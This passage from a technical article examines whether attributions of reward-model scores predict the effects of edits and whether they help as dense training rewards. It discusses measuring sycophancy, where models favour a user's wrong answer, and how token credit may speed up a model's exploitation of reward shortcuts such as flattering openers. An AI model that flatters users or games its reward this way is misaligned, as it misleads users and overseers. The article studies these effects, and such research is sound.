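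Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by editing the prompt instead of the response. They took questions for which the reward model already scored the correct answer highest and added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong one. The models then scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Changing the prompt can change the arbitrary offset in the scores, so a difference between scores before and after this edit would mean little. They therefore compared only answers to the same edited prompt.

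## Do attributions predict what edits do?

Rewriting every sentence of a long response and scoring each version takes a lot of work, while computing a gradient heat map takes little. If heat maps predicted how edits change the score, a developer could skip most of the rewriting. Checking this requires attributions and score changes for the same spans of the same responses, and a measure of how well they agree.

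### Measures of agreement

Suppose a response has five sentences. The table gives invented attributions, along with the drop in score when a rewriter neutralises each sentence.

| Sentence | Attribution | Drop in score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the sentences in the two columns:

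ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of sentences and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of sentence i. Here the squared differences sum to 8, so ρ is 0.6. Because only the order counts, ρ can compare methods that use different scales, but it would also be 1 for attributions that were all ten times too large.

Sign agreement, the share of sentences whose attribution and drop have the same sign, is 80 percent here. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026), which measures how prompt tokens influence a language model's training text, weights each sign by the size of the true effect, so mistakes about negligible effects hardly count. With this weighting, sign agreement is 93 percent.

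Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest attributions that are also among the k largest drops. For k = 2 it is 100 percent. It is close to how people use heat maps, since they look at the brightest spots. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) draws on input from practitioners to define it and stricter versions that also require the same sign or rank.

These figures are weak evidence, though they look good. Unrelated rankings have an average ρ of 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five sentences, so a ρ of 0.6 is unremarkable. Every drop in the table is positive, so shuffling the attributions among the sentences would still give a sign agreement of 80 percent. Two sentences picked at random would have an average overlap of k/n, or 40 percent, and would match perfectly one time in ten. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* uses an overlap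 measure that is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. One such measure is (overlap − k/n) / (1 − k/n).

A fair test compares the attributions' predictions with rankings of the sentences by length and by position, not just with chance. Long sentences tend to have larger attributions and larger effects, so the two could correlate even if the attributions reflected only length.

### Deletion curves

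Researchers more often test attributions by deleting several spans together. Let R be the k spans with the highest attributions. The two standard measures, adapted here from classifiers to rewards, are

comprehensiveness = r(x, y) − r(x, y without R)

sufficiency = r(x, y) − r(x, only R).

If R contains what the score depends on, deleting R should lower the score a lot, and keeping only R should lower it little. Good attributions therefore have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The prompt's arbitrary offset cancels in both measures.

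The toy reward gives 1 point for the opener and 4 for naming the capital at least once. Its leave-one-out scores are (1, 0, 0), and its Shapley values are (1, 2, 2). The table breaks ties in favour of the answer.

| Method | k | Spans in R | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | Opener | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley | 1 | Answer | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | Opener, answer | 1 | 0 |
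| Shapley | 2 | Answer, restatement | 4 | 1 |

With one span, leave-one-out does better on comprehensiveness and Shapley does better on sufficiency, but both results reverse with two spans. Deleting two random spans lowers the reward by 2 points on average, so the second leave-one-out row is worse than chance on comprehensiveness, even though the leave-one-out scores correctly give the effect of deleting any one span.

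A deletion curve repeats the measurement for increasing values of k, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) averages over the curve. Averaging over the two values of k above makes Shapley look better on both measures, which hides the reversal. The same paper treats negative comprehensiveness as a sign that attributions may be unfaithful, but this inference is only safe if spans are ranked by signed attribution. Sarpong and Commey describe a version that ranks spans by absolute attribution, so the top spans could include a rude sentence with an attribution of −2. Deleting that sentence would raise the score, as its attribution predicts, but comprehensiveness would be negative.

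They also list completeness as a separate faithfulness test. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness by construction, so this test can't help choose between them.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared error from predicting the change in score as the sum of the deleted spans' attributions. On the toy reward, the infidelity ranking of leave-one-out and Shapley depends on which deletions are tested. Leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 and Shapley 2.67 when each test deletes a single span, but 4.57 and 2.29 when the tests cover all seven possible deletions equally.

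Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is incompletely specified, and that the explanation's purpose has to determine the rest. A developer looking for shortcuts wants to know how the score changes when a writer edits a particular passage, so the comparisons should be edits of that passage rather than deletions of 90 percent of the text. Sufficiency suits this purpose least, because it is measured on responses that are mostly blank.

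### Disagreement without error

An attribution can differ from the effect of an edit even when both numbers are correct. In the toy response, deleting the answer and the restatement together lowers the score by 4 points, but deleting either one alone doesn't change it. No pair of fixed numbers for the two sentences can predict all three results by addition, because each number would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 4. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a general version of this for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that attributing to groups of features avoids the problem. In the toy reward, a single attribution of 4 to the group "names the capital" predicts the effect of the joint deletion exactly.

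The effect of an edit also depends on the replacement text. Deleting "Great question!" may lower the score by 1 point, while replacing it with "Here is the answer." lowers it by only 0.2, because the neutral opener itself adds 0.8. A heat map that attributes 1 point to "Great question!" is therefore consistent with a rewrite that lowers the score by 0.2, since the heat map compares the phrase with no opener and the rewrite compares it with a different one.

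Reber and colleagues distinguish an attribute's average effect on scores among responses that have it from its average effect among those that lack it, and the two can differ a lot. An attribution exists only for text that is present, so the right comparison is with the effect among responses that have the attribute.

An attribution should be called wrong only when it fails to estimate what it is meant to estimate. The one-step gradient, for instance, is meant to estimate how the score changes when filler replaces one token, so it can be tested by making that replacement and rescoring the response. Wu and colleagues judge their gradient estimates by how well language models learn from them, not by comparing them with the effects of real replacements.

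Some evidence on the accuracy of such estimates comes from language models. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrinks one token's internal state at one layer of a small Qwen model and compares the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability with the drop the gradient predicts. On eight solutions to school-level maths problems, the median drop among the quarter of cases with the largest effects was within about 10 percent of the prediction. This is encouraging, but a median can be accurate even if individual predictions miss widely in both directions. Shrinking a state at one layer is also a gentler change than replacing a word, so the result may not hold for word replacements.

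### Components of two reward models

The most direct evidence from reward models comes from Nadaf, who compared attributions with interventions for internal components rather than tokens. Nadaf computed attributions on about 695 preference pairs per model but used only one pair from each of three categories for this comparison. The table shows the rank correlation, over 64 components, between a component's absolute attribution and the absolute effect of swapping its activity.

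| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

With 64 components, unrelated rankings would give correlations within about ±0.25 in 95 percent of cases. Three of the six values fall outside that range, and all three are negative. This evidence is limited, and the result can depend on which correlation measure is used. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the effects instead of their ranks, was +0.42.

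The attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final token's state, whereas the intervention replaces the component's output at every position with its output from the rejected response, then reruns all the later layers. Early layers affect the score almost entirely through later ones, so they should have low attributions and large intervention effects.

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the first feed-forward layer had the largest intervention effect, 30.3 points, without a notable attribution. The two responses in a helpfulness pair differ by only 6.4 points on average, so swapping this layer's activity changed the score by far more than replacing the whole response typically would. The procedure matches tokens by position, which puts the activity for one word in the place of another, so much of the 30-point effect may come from scrambling the text.

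The last feed-forward layer had the largest attribution, 5.6 points, but an intervention effect near zero. The swapping procedure may explain this, because it copies activity only for the positions that both sequences have. If the preferred response is longer, its final token keeps its original activity. The reward head reads only that token, so swapping the last feed-forward layer doesn't change the score. Nadaf explains such cases by redundancy, meaning that parallel paths compensate for the change, but this can't be right for the last layer, since only a normalisation step and the reward head come after it. Rerunning the test with the two responses aligned at their final tokens would show how much of the negative correlation comes from the mismatch in positions.

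### Integrated gradients and ablation in language models

Im, Oldfield and colleagues got a more favourable result in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026). They studied how a user's suggestion that someone is in the wrong changes a language model's reasoning about an ethical dilemma. They trained a small network that adds a correction to the model's internal state at each token, halfway through the layers, to make the model behave as if the prompt did, or didn't, contain the suggestion. They then used integrated gradients to divide the total effect among the tokens' corrections, removed corrections one at a time, and measured the actual effect of each removal.

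The median rank correlation between integrated-gradients attribution and removal effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. As a control, Im and colleagues ranked the corrections by size alone, which gave 0.36 and 0.53. Integrated gradients therefore improved on the control by only 0.22 and 0.15.

The way they chose the corrections also raises the figures. For each text, they tested the five corrections with the largest absolute attributions and five random ones. If the first five all have larger positive effects than the other five, a method that detects only this difference and orders the corrections within each group at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.76, which is higher than both medians. The results are good evidence that integrated gradients can separate strong corrections from weak ones, but they give little evidence about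 whether the method can rank the strong ones.

This setting also avoids the blended word embeddings that make integrated gradients hard to trust on text. The baseline is the model's normal state, with no correction, and the path only scales the corrections up from zero.

### Planting a shortcut

Another approach is to train a model whose decisive words are known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this with classifiers for film reviews and toxic comments in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They invented tokens, inserted them into copies of training texts, and set the copies' labels by a rule. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another "negative". In a harder version, both tokens are present and their order determines the label.

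To confirm that a model had learned the rule, they tested it on new texts that all contained the shortcut. Models trained with the planted examples scored close to 100 percent, while models trained only on the original data scored 50 percent, which is chance. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the answers, and a faithful method should rank them highest. The table shows the share of BERT's top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one in the single-token tests and the top two in the ordered-pair tests.

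| Method | Short reviews, single token | Short reviews, ordered pair | Long reviews, single token | Long reviews, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

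The simplest method, the length of the gradient, performed best, even though it has no sign and measures only sensitivity. The ranking was very different for an LSTM, where gradient times input found the single token every time, while the length of the gradient found only about half of the planted tokens in most tests. A method's success on one type of network therefore doesn't carry over to another, which is a problem for applying these results to a reward model.

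BERT may also be a special case for gradient times input. In all nine BERT tests, integrated gradients from a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input, with both 100 and 1,000 steps. BERT rescales each token's combined input vector to a standard size before its first layer, so shrinking that vector towards zero barely changes the output. If Bastings and colleagues took gradients with respect to the vector before rescaling, both methods were measuring the effect of this shrinking, which would explain the identical results. Llama-type networks also pass the original vector on to later layers, so its size does affect their output.

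Planted shortcuts are easier targets than real ones because they decide the label on their own, whereas a reward model might add 0.3 points for flattery on top of many other small effects. The test also checks only whether the right tokens rank highest, not whether their attributions have the right size. But a developer could adapt it to reward models fairly easily by inserting an invented token into some of the preferred responses, training a reward model on the pairs, confirming that adding the token raises the score, and seeing which attribution methods find it.

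### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no test of whether attributions predict the effects of edits could validate integrated gradients or Shapley values for every model. Suppose a reward depends only on politeness, measured from 0 to 1, and that the baseline has a politeness of 0 and the response has a politeness of 1. In one reward model, the score rises steadily from 0 to 2. In another, it rises from 0 to 3 at the halfway point and then falls to 2. By completeness, politeness gets an attribution of 2 in both. Making the response slightly less polite lowers the score in the first model and raises it in the second, but the developer can't tell from the attribution which model they have.

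The theorem generalises the example. It covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. The user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output behaves near the real input, such as "rising" and "falling". Call specificity the probability of accepting "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when "falling" is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then, for any decision rule,

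specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin already achieves 1. The proof builds a model that behaves in any chosen way near the input, then adds straight segments further away and bends them until the attribution has any desired value. This requires a baseline outside the region of interest and a class of models rich enough to contain these functions, which ordinary neural networks are.

The theorem covers the worst case, and training doesn't select for the most misleading models, so the attributions of a particular trained reward model may still be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues also study typical cases. For one very simple family of random curves, they prove that the sign of the attribution contradicts the local slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images, and tested how well attributions predict whether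 slightly raising or lowering one feature would increase the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

None of those datasets is text, and the tests used small changes to one feature, which suits plain gradients. Replacing a sentence is a large change, and it may be closer to the baseline comparison used in integrated gradients. If an edit turns the whole response into the baseline, completeness gives its effect exactly. The proof also assumes features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but a span that is either present or absent has only two. Shapley values can still fail to predict the effect of deleting such a span, since the toy reward and r = 4bc give two sentences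 the same Shapley values and opposite deletion effects.

The theorem doesn't apply to leave-one-out scores, because they violate completeness. It doesn't apply to plain gradients either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these are always correct for a small enough change. For larger changes, they recommend evaluating the model directly. In their example, checking ten continuous features this way can take about 20,000 evaluations, because the test searches a whole region for any effect. A developer who already has a particular rewrite in mind needs only one evaluation to see how it changes the score.

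### A study that would settle it

Attributions could still help in deciding which rewrites to try. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing a preference-trained reward model's token or sentence attributions with the effects of fluent edits. Parekh and colleagues came closest with their deletion tests on essay scorers, but those models learned from absolute marks, and deleting words leaves broken text.

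*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* includes similar tests for language models, using controlled edits and activations swapped in from another context. Under one of its criteria, an attribution succeeds if at least one of its top five tokens is in the passage containing the evidence. If that passage makes up a tenth of the text, five randomly chosen tokens would meet this criterion 41 percent of the time, so a study of reward models should use a stricter one.

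A fairly small study would be enough. It could take 200 responses of 20 sentences each and have two language models each write a neutral replacement of about the same length for every sentence. That requires 8,000 rewrites and 8,200 forward passes per reward model, preferably in 32-bit precision. For each response, the researchers would calculate the rank correlation between attributions and edit effects, and the overlap of the top three sentences. If attributions and edit effects were unrelated, the correlation for a single response would have a standard deviation of 0.23, but the average over 200 responses would have one of only 0.016, so the study could detect even a weak relationship.

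The second set of rewrites shows how high the correlation could be. If the effects of the two sets correlate at 0.64 and their errors are independent, even perfect attributions would correlate with either set at √0.64 = 0.8, so a method that reached 0.7 would be close to the limit. The rankings by length and by position serve as baselines. If the length ranking reached 0.5 and integrated gradients 0.52, the heat map would predict the effects barely better than length.

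The researchers should also rewrite some pairs of sentences together, particularly pairs that repeat each other, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* does the equivalent for prompt tokens. If the study only rewrote sentences one at a time, a low attribution for a redundant sentence would look correct whenever rewriting that sentence had no effect, and the study would miss the 4 points that the two sentences together add to the score.

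The study would need several reward models, because the effects of removing text differ between networks. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) deleted the same text from yes-or-no questions given to different language models and compared the effects on their answers. Agreement between models was 0.451 for deleted sentences and only 0.168 for deleted single words. When sentences were deleted, the strength of the effect on the models' internal states was largely consistent across models, but the direction in which the answer shifted was much less so. When single words were deleted, agreement on direction almost disappeared. A developer who can't access the gradients of a closed reward model therefore shouldn't assume that a word-level heat map from an open one is an adequate substitute.

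## Does better training show that the attributions are right?

Researchers have tested attributions as training signals more often than as explanations. In these experiments, language models often learn faster or reach higher scores when each token receives its own share of the reward. Although wrong credit should mislead the model, this improvement doesn't show that the shares are roughly right, because a large part of it doesn't depend on their being right.

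### Any division with the right total will do

Reinforcement learning treats each token a language model writes as a choice that can receive a reward. Usually only the last token receives the reward model's score, r(x, y), but a dense reward gives every token its own reward rₜ, such as its attribution. Each token may also carry a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The return of a response is the sum of its rewards, and the goal of training is to maximise the average return.

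Suppose a division satisfies

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = r(x, y)

for every response. Each response then has the same return as before, so every language model has the same average return as before, and the best language model is also the same. Cao and colleagues prove this for SCAR, their Shapley method, by adding up the rewards in this way. The argument never uses the individual values. For the full toy response, (1, 2, 2), (5, 0, 0) and (−95, 50, 50) all sum to 5. Even random numbers would pass, provided that the last token made up the difference.

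The argument assumes that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount of 1 percent per token, a reward at token 200 would count 14 percent as much as one at the first token, so moving credit to earlier tokens would raise the return.

It also requires the attributions to sum to r(x, y). Attributions that satisfy completeness sum to r(x, y) minus a blank response's score, which can vary with length. In the earlier example with 40 and 12 tokens, the longer response scored 1.9 points higher, but its attributions summed to only 1.2 more. A developer who trains on such attributions should add the blank response's score back, for instance at the last token.

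Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for ABC, their attention rule, but their argument is different and has a gap. It relies on a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The theorem lets a developer assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, which here is an unfinished text, and add an extra reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Over a whole response, the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so they can't affect which response is best if all finished responses have the same potential.

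The potential in Chan and colleagues' proof is

Φ(s) = r_C · (α₁ + … + αₜ),

where r_C is the score of the finished response and the α's are its attention weights. Both depend on text that the model hasn't written yet. "The capital is" could continue with "Canberra" or "Sydney", so one unfinished text would have two potentials, and Φ is not a function of the state as the theorem requires. If the model always picks its most likely token, the continuation is unique, but Φ then changes whenever training changes the model.

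The final potential is also r_C rather than a constant. Their first formula adds the attention-based credits to the original reward, so the total is 2r(x, y). Doubling every score keeps the ranking of responses but halves the relative weight of the drift penalty. Their second formula fixes this by weighting the two rewards by β and 1 − β, which brings the total back to r(x, y). The conclusion then follows from adding up the rewards, even for β = 1, which their proof leaves out. Koo and colleagues also build a potential from attributions of the finished response, and the same fix works for their rewards.

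### The same goal, but a different path

Training may not move towards the optimum even if the optimum is unchanged. Most algorithms credit a token only with the rewards from that token onwards. This is normally harmless, because a choice can't affect rewards the model has already received. But when the rewards are attributions of a finished response, a later sentence can change an earlier sentence's share.

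Suppose a model has written "Great question! The capital is Canberra." and can now either stop or restate the answer. The toy reward is 5 either way. If the model stops, the Shapley values are 1 for the first sentence and 4 for the second. If it restates the answer, the values are 1, 2 and 2, because the answer's 4 points are split between the two statements. The credit after that choice is therefore 2 for restating and 0 for stopping, so training reinforces the repetition even though it adds nothing to the reward. Crediting spans in reading order avoids this because the restatement then gets 0.

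An even spread has a similar problem. Suppose a response scores 5 whether it ends at token 10 or token 20. From token 10 onwards, ending there earns 0.5, while continuing to token 20 earns 11 × 0.25 = 2.75. With a score of −5, ending at token 10 is better. For a preference-trained reward model, the arbitrary offset in the scores could therefore decide whether training favours long or short responses. The sum argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the total.

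### Attention and Shapley rewards against an even spread

The even spread is still a useful control because it provides a dense reward with no information about which tokens matter. The table shows the trained models' rewards, as scored by the reward model itself. Chan and colleagues averaged these over training, while Cao and colleagues measured them on test prompts afterwards, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

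| Study and task | Final token only | Even spread | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues, summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues, dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues, positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Cao and colleagues, summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Cao and colleagues, dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

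In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, spreading the reward by attention scored 0.77 points higher than giving a single final reward, but spreading it evenly was alone enough to gain 0.66 points. The differences on summaries are within the margin of error. Attention clearly helped only on the film reviews, where the even spread did worse than the final reward.

Another control on that task took the attention weights from the language model being trained instead of from the reward model. It did slightly better than the even spread and about as well as the final reward. So the reward model's attention seems to contain something useful that attention in general doesn't. This might just be a tendency to put credit near the end of the response, which the experiment can't separate from credit for particular words.

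Dense rewards also made training more stable. When the film reviews had to be 140 to 160 tokens long, runs with a single final reward often failed, but runs with any of the dense rewards didn't. Since spreading the reward evenly over the tokens worked equally well for stability, this result is not evidence that the attention-based attributions are right.

Cao and colleagues used the same code for the film reviews and the dialogue task, yet the even spread and the final reward switched ranks on both. On film reviews, results with the final reward varied a lot between runs (±0.86), which could explain the switch there. The control is apparently not very stable, so a margin of 0.1 points over it means little.

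SCAR's lead of 2.67 points over the even spread on summaries is much harder to dismiss and is the best evidence in this group that the placement of credit matters. Very precise placement may not be necessary, though. In one run each, crediting whole phrases worked about as well as crediting single tokens and took 7 GPU-hours per thousand training steps instead of 48.

Koo and colleagues tried Shapley and LIME attributions on the same dialogue data with the same reward model. They converted the attributions into positive shares, used those shares to divide 80 percent of the reward among the tokens, and left 20 percent on the final token. They also mixed several attributions, trying 25 sets of weights and keeping the set with the highest validation reward. The win rates below come from an AI judge that compared each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning.

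| Training reward | Dialogue, reward | Dialogue, win rate | UltraFeedback, reward | UltraFeedback, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final token only | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| Shapley | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| Shapley and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |

In one study, training with untuned Shapley values earned less dialogue reward than training with attention, while Cao and colleagues found the opposite. If training results measured correctness, Shapley values would be more accurate than attention in one study and less accurate in the other. The results more likely differ because the two studies used the values differently. SCAR, Cao and colleagues' method, keeps negative credits and uses longer spans.

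The tuned mixture doesn't validate the attributions either, because Koo and colleagues chose its weights for their training results. Most of the tuned mixtures still put a lot of credit on the final token. Koo and colleagues suspect that this token can't be ignored because the reward model is itself trained on the score at that token. Adding attention to the best mixture lowered its dialogue reward from 6.58 to 5.74, although the tuning could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues think the drop came from too few tuning trials. They did not test spreading credit evenly across tokens.

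### Gradient weights on top of step rewards

Wu and colleagues get larger gains with a method they call P2T (process-to-token), which doesn't preserve the sum. They start from GRPO, a training algorithm that samples several solutions to the same problem and gives every token of a solution the same credit, based on how that solution compares with the others. To this they add a reward from a process reward model. For token i in a step with reward R_s, it is

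Rᵢ = R_s + η · wᵢ · R_s, with wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σ|Iⱼ|,

where Iᵢ is the gradient estimate of what replacing the token with a null token would do, and η is 0.5 by default. Every token gets the full step reward plus a share of a small bonus. A step of N tokens therefore hands out (N + η) · R_s in total, so a good step earns more if it is longer.

The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven maths benchmarks.

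| Training signal | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 48.0 |
| With step rewards, the same for all tokens of a step | 50.6 |
| With token weights, padding as null token | 53.8 |
| With signed token weights | 52.6 |
| With token weights, average embedding as null token | 52.5 |
| With token weights, zero vector as null token | 51.4 |
| With token weights, end-of-turn marker as null token | 50.3 |

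The relevant comparison is between 50.6 and 53.8, since the first 2.6 points come from consulting a second model. It is also close to a comparison with a bonus spread evenly over the tokens. In a step of 50 tokens, the bonus averages only 1 percent of the step reward per token, so spreading it evenly would hardly change anything. The gain of 3.2 points must then come from the uneven weights or from chance. Wu and colleagues give a single figure per setting, with no spread between training runs. It is also a little odd that a quarter of the bonus apparently did as much as all of it, with accuracy staying between 53.2 and 53.8 as η went from 0.25 to 1.

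The signed weights are the clearest evidence that weights can match the attributions better and still train a less accurate model. Suppose a step has a reward of 0.8, and two of its tokens have attributions of +0.3 and −0.2, with zero for the rest. The unsigned rule gives these two tokens 1.04 and 0.96, and every other token 0.8, so the token that lowered the score gets more reward than tokens that had no effect. The signed rule gives it 0.64, which matches the attribution better, but accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the unsigned rule. Wu and colleagues suggest this happens because positive and negative terms don't balance within a step. The signs of one-step gradients could also be too noisy to help.

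The choice of null token made a difference of 3.5 points, more than the gain from token weights. With the end-of-turn marker as the null token, the model did no better than with plain step rewards. This counts against the idea that any uneven weights would improve training, since all four versions use the same formula and the same gradients. Wu and colleagues attribute the ranking of the four versions to how neutral each null token is to the reward model.

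That is plausible, but it doesn't make padding the correct baseline. For each null token, the gradient estimates how the score would change if that particular token replaced the word. All four estimates could be accurate, and the training results would only show which one is most useful. Changing the null token may also change how concentrated the weights are.

### Gradients of a judge's verdict

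*Grad2Reward* does preserve the sum. Its judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, decides whether a response meets a criterion, such as mentioning a drug's side effects. If the response meets it, the method divides the points for that criterion among the response's tokens according to the gradient of the verdict. Each token's return includes its own share and those of all later tokens.

The method compares these returns with the average over all tokens in a group of responses, so a token's position can affect whether training makes it more or less likely. For example, suppose two four-token responses score 1 and 0, and each score is divided evenly among the response's tokens. The returns are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the first response and 0 throughout the second, so the average is 0.31. The last token of the good response has a below-average return, so training makes that token less likely.

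For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the results on four sets of open-ended medical and scientific questions were as follows.

| Training signal | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward per response | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| Gradient size (L1 norm) | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| Gradient size (L2 norm) | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
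| Gradient times input | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 44.6 |

*Grad2Reward* reports that all the gradient-based rewards clearly beat ordinary training. But the scores for ordinary training in that comparison (32.2, 27.7, 41.2 and 36.2) are the same as the untrained model's scores in the main results, which looks like a mistake. The first row above therefore shows the scores for ordinary training from the main results. Compared with those scores, weighting by gradient size brings no average gain, while gradient times input still brings an average gain of 2.9 points.

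This makes the gradient sizes a better control than intended, because they show that a dense reward from the same judge isn't enough. They also make it harder to treat training results as a measure of faithfulness. Keeping the sign helped here but hurt in P2T. Gradient times input beat gradient size here, but the ranking was reversed in Bastings and colleagues' planted-shortcut tests on BERT, which used different networks.

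### What a shuffled control can tell

Spreading the score evenly over a response's tokens differs from using attributions in two ways. It ignores which tokens matter, and it doesn't concentrate the weight on a few of them. A developer can separate these differences by randomly shuffling each response's attribution weights among its tokens, which keeps their total and concentration the same.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, ran this control on a language model that handles retail orders with software tools. They divided the same credit evenly over all turns, put it on the turns that made visible progress, or put it on random turns. After one training update, the average score on held-out tasks was 0.563 with even credit, 0.510 with credit on the progress turns and 0.513 with credit on random turns. Concentrating the credit lowered the score, and choosing turns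 by visible progress rather than at random made no measurable difference. This is because success took a chain of five to eight steps, such as looking up the customer and the order, while the visible progress nearly always came at the last step. Without the random version, one might have concluded that the credit was on the wrong turns.

In *Let Credit Follow Computation*, Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026) use the concentration of a language model's attention at each token to decide how much of the later reward flows back past it. Together with a matching value function, this raised accuracy to 61.4 percent, against 53.8 for GRPO. Shuffling the per-token values or replacing them with a fixed schedule based only on position reduced the gain, so the values carry information specific to each response. Shi and colleagues explicitly do not claim, though, that attention shows which tokens caused the reward.

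Better training does not show that the attributions are right, because good training credit and a faithful attribution measure different things. Training credit should measure how a choice changes the expected score, given everything the model would go on to write, while an attribution describes one finished text. The leave-one-out scores of the toy response, (1, 0, 0), are exactly right about single deletions, but a model trained on them would never learn to answer "Canberra". Spreading the score evenly is wrong about every word, yet it often trains a model well.

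Even credit that closely matches the best direction for a training update can fail to improve accuracy much. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, estimated the value of each step in a maths solution by sampling continuations and counting how many reached the correct answer. The part of the update that only a dense reward can supply agreed well with an independent estimate of the best direction (a cosine of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), while a shuffled version had a cosine of −0.01. Yet adding this credit with a small weight changed accuracy by less than 3 points compared with rewarding only the final answer, and a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

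In the same study, doubling the learning rate raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 1.9 points on one small model. A dense reward that makes the updates larger could have a similar effect, which is a reason to doubt claims about faster learning. Some methods guard against this by fixing the total credit. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses weights that average 1 over a response, and *ARCA* (2026) uses weights that sum to 1. P2T doesn't fix the total, so it would need to be compared with a baseline whose learning rate has been retuned.

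A convincing experiment on reward models would compare training with the attributions to training with the same attributions shuffled, and with weights that follow only the average attribution at each position. Another control would use attributions from a second reward model but keep the total score from the first. If the second model's attributions work equally well, the weights probably reflect which words matter in any good answer, and little that is specific to the first model. If the original attributions beat all these controls, that would show they carry usable information about the score. Whether they are faithful would still depend on how well they predict the effects of edits.

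### Does credit for a shortcut speed up its exploitation?

A faithful attribution must credit "Great question!" with the point it earns in the toy reward. Under any division of the reward that preserves the sum, the best model will open every reply with this phrase, so the division can only affect how soon a model learns to do this.

There is good reason to expect a model trained on token-level attributions to learn sooner than one given only a final score. ABC, SCAR and Koo and colleagues' method all use PPO, a training algorithm in which a second network, the value function, predicts how much reward is still to come. In the usual version, the direct influence of a reward k tokens later is multiplied by λᵏ, and the remaining credit has to come through the value function. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, a score of 5 that arrives 100 tokens after the opener contributes only 0.03 points to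 it directly. Early in training, when the value function predicts nothing useful, the opener receives almost no other credit for that score. An attribution of 1 on the opener counts in full from the first update.

Correct answers benefit in the same way, and they earn more points in the toy reward. But a model can write "Great question!" in reply to anything, while it can name the capital only if it knows it. If the attributions wrongly gave all 5 points to "Canberra", the model would learn to add "Great question!" more slowly. So a steeper reward curve could partly reflect faster exploitation, and the reward model's own scores can't show this.

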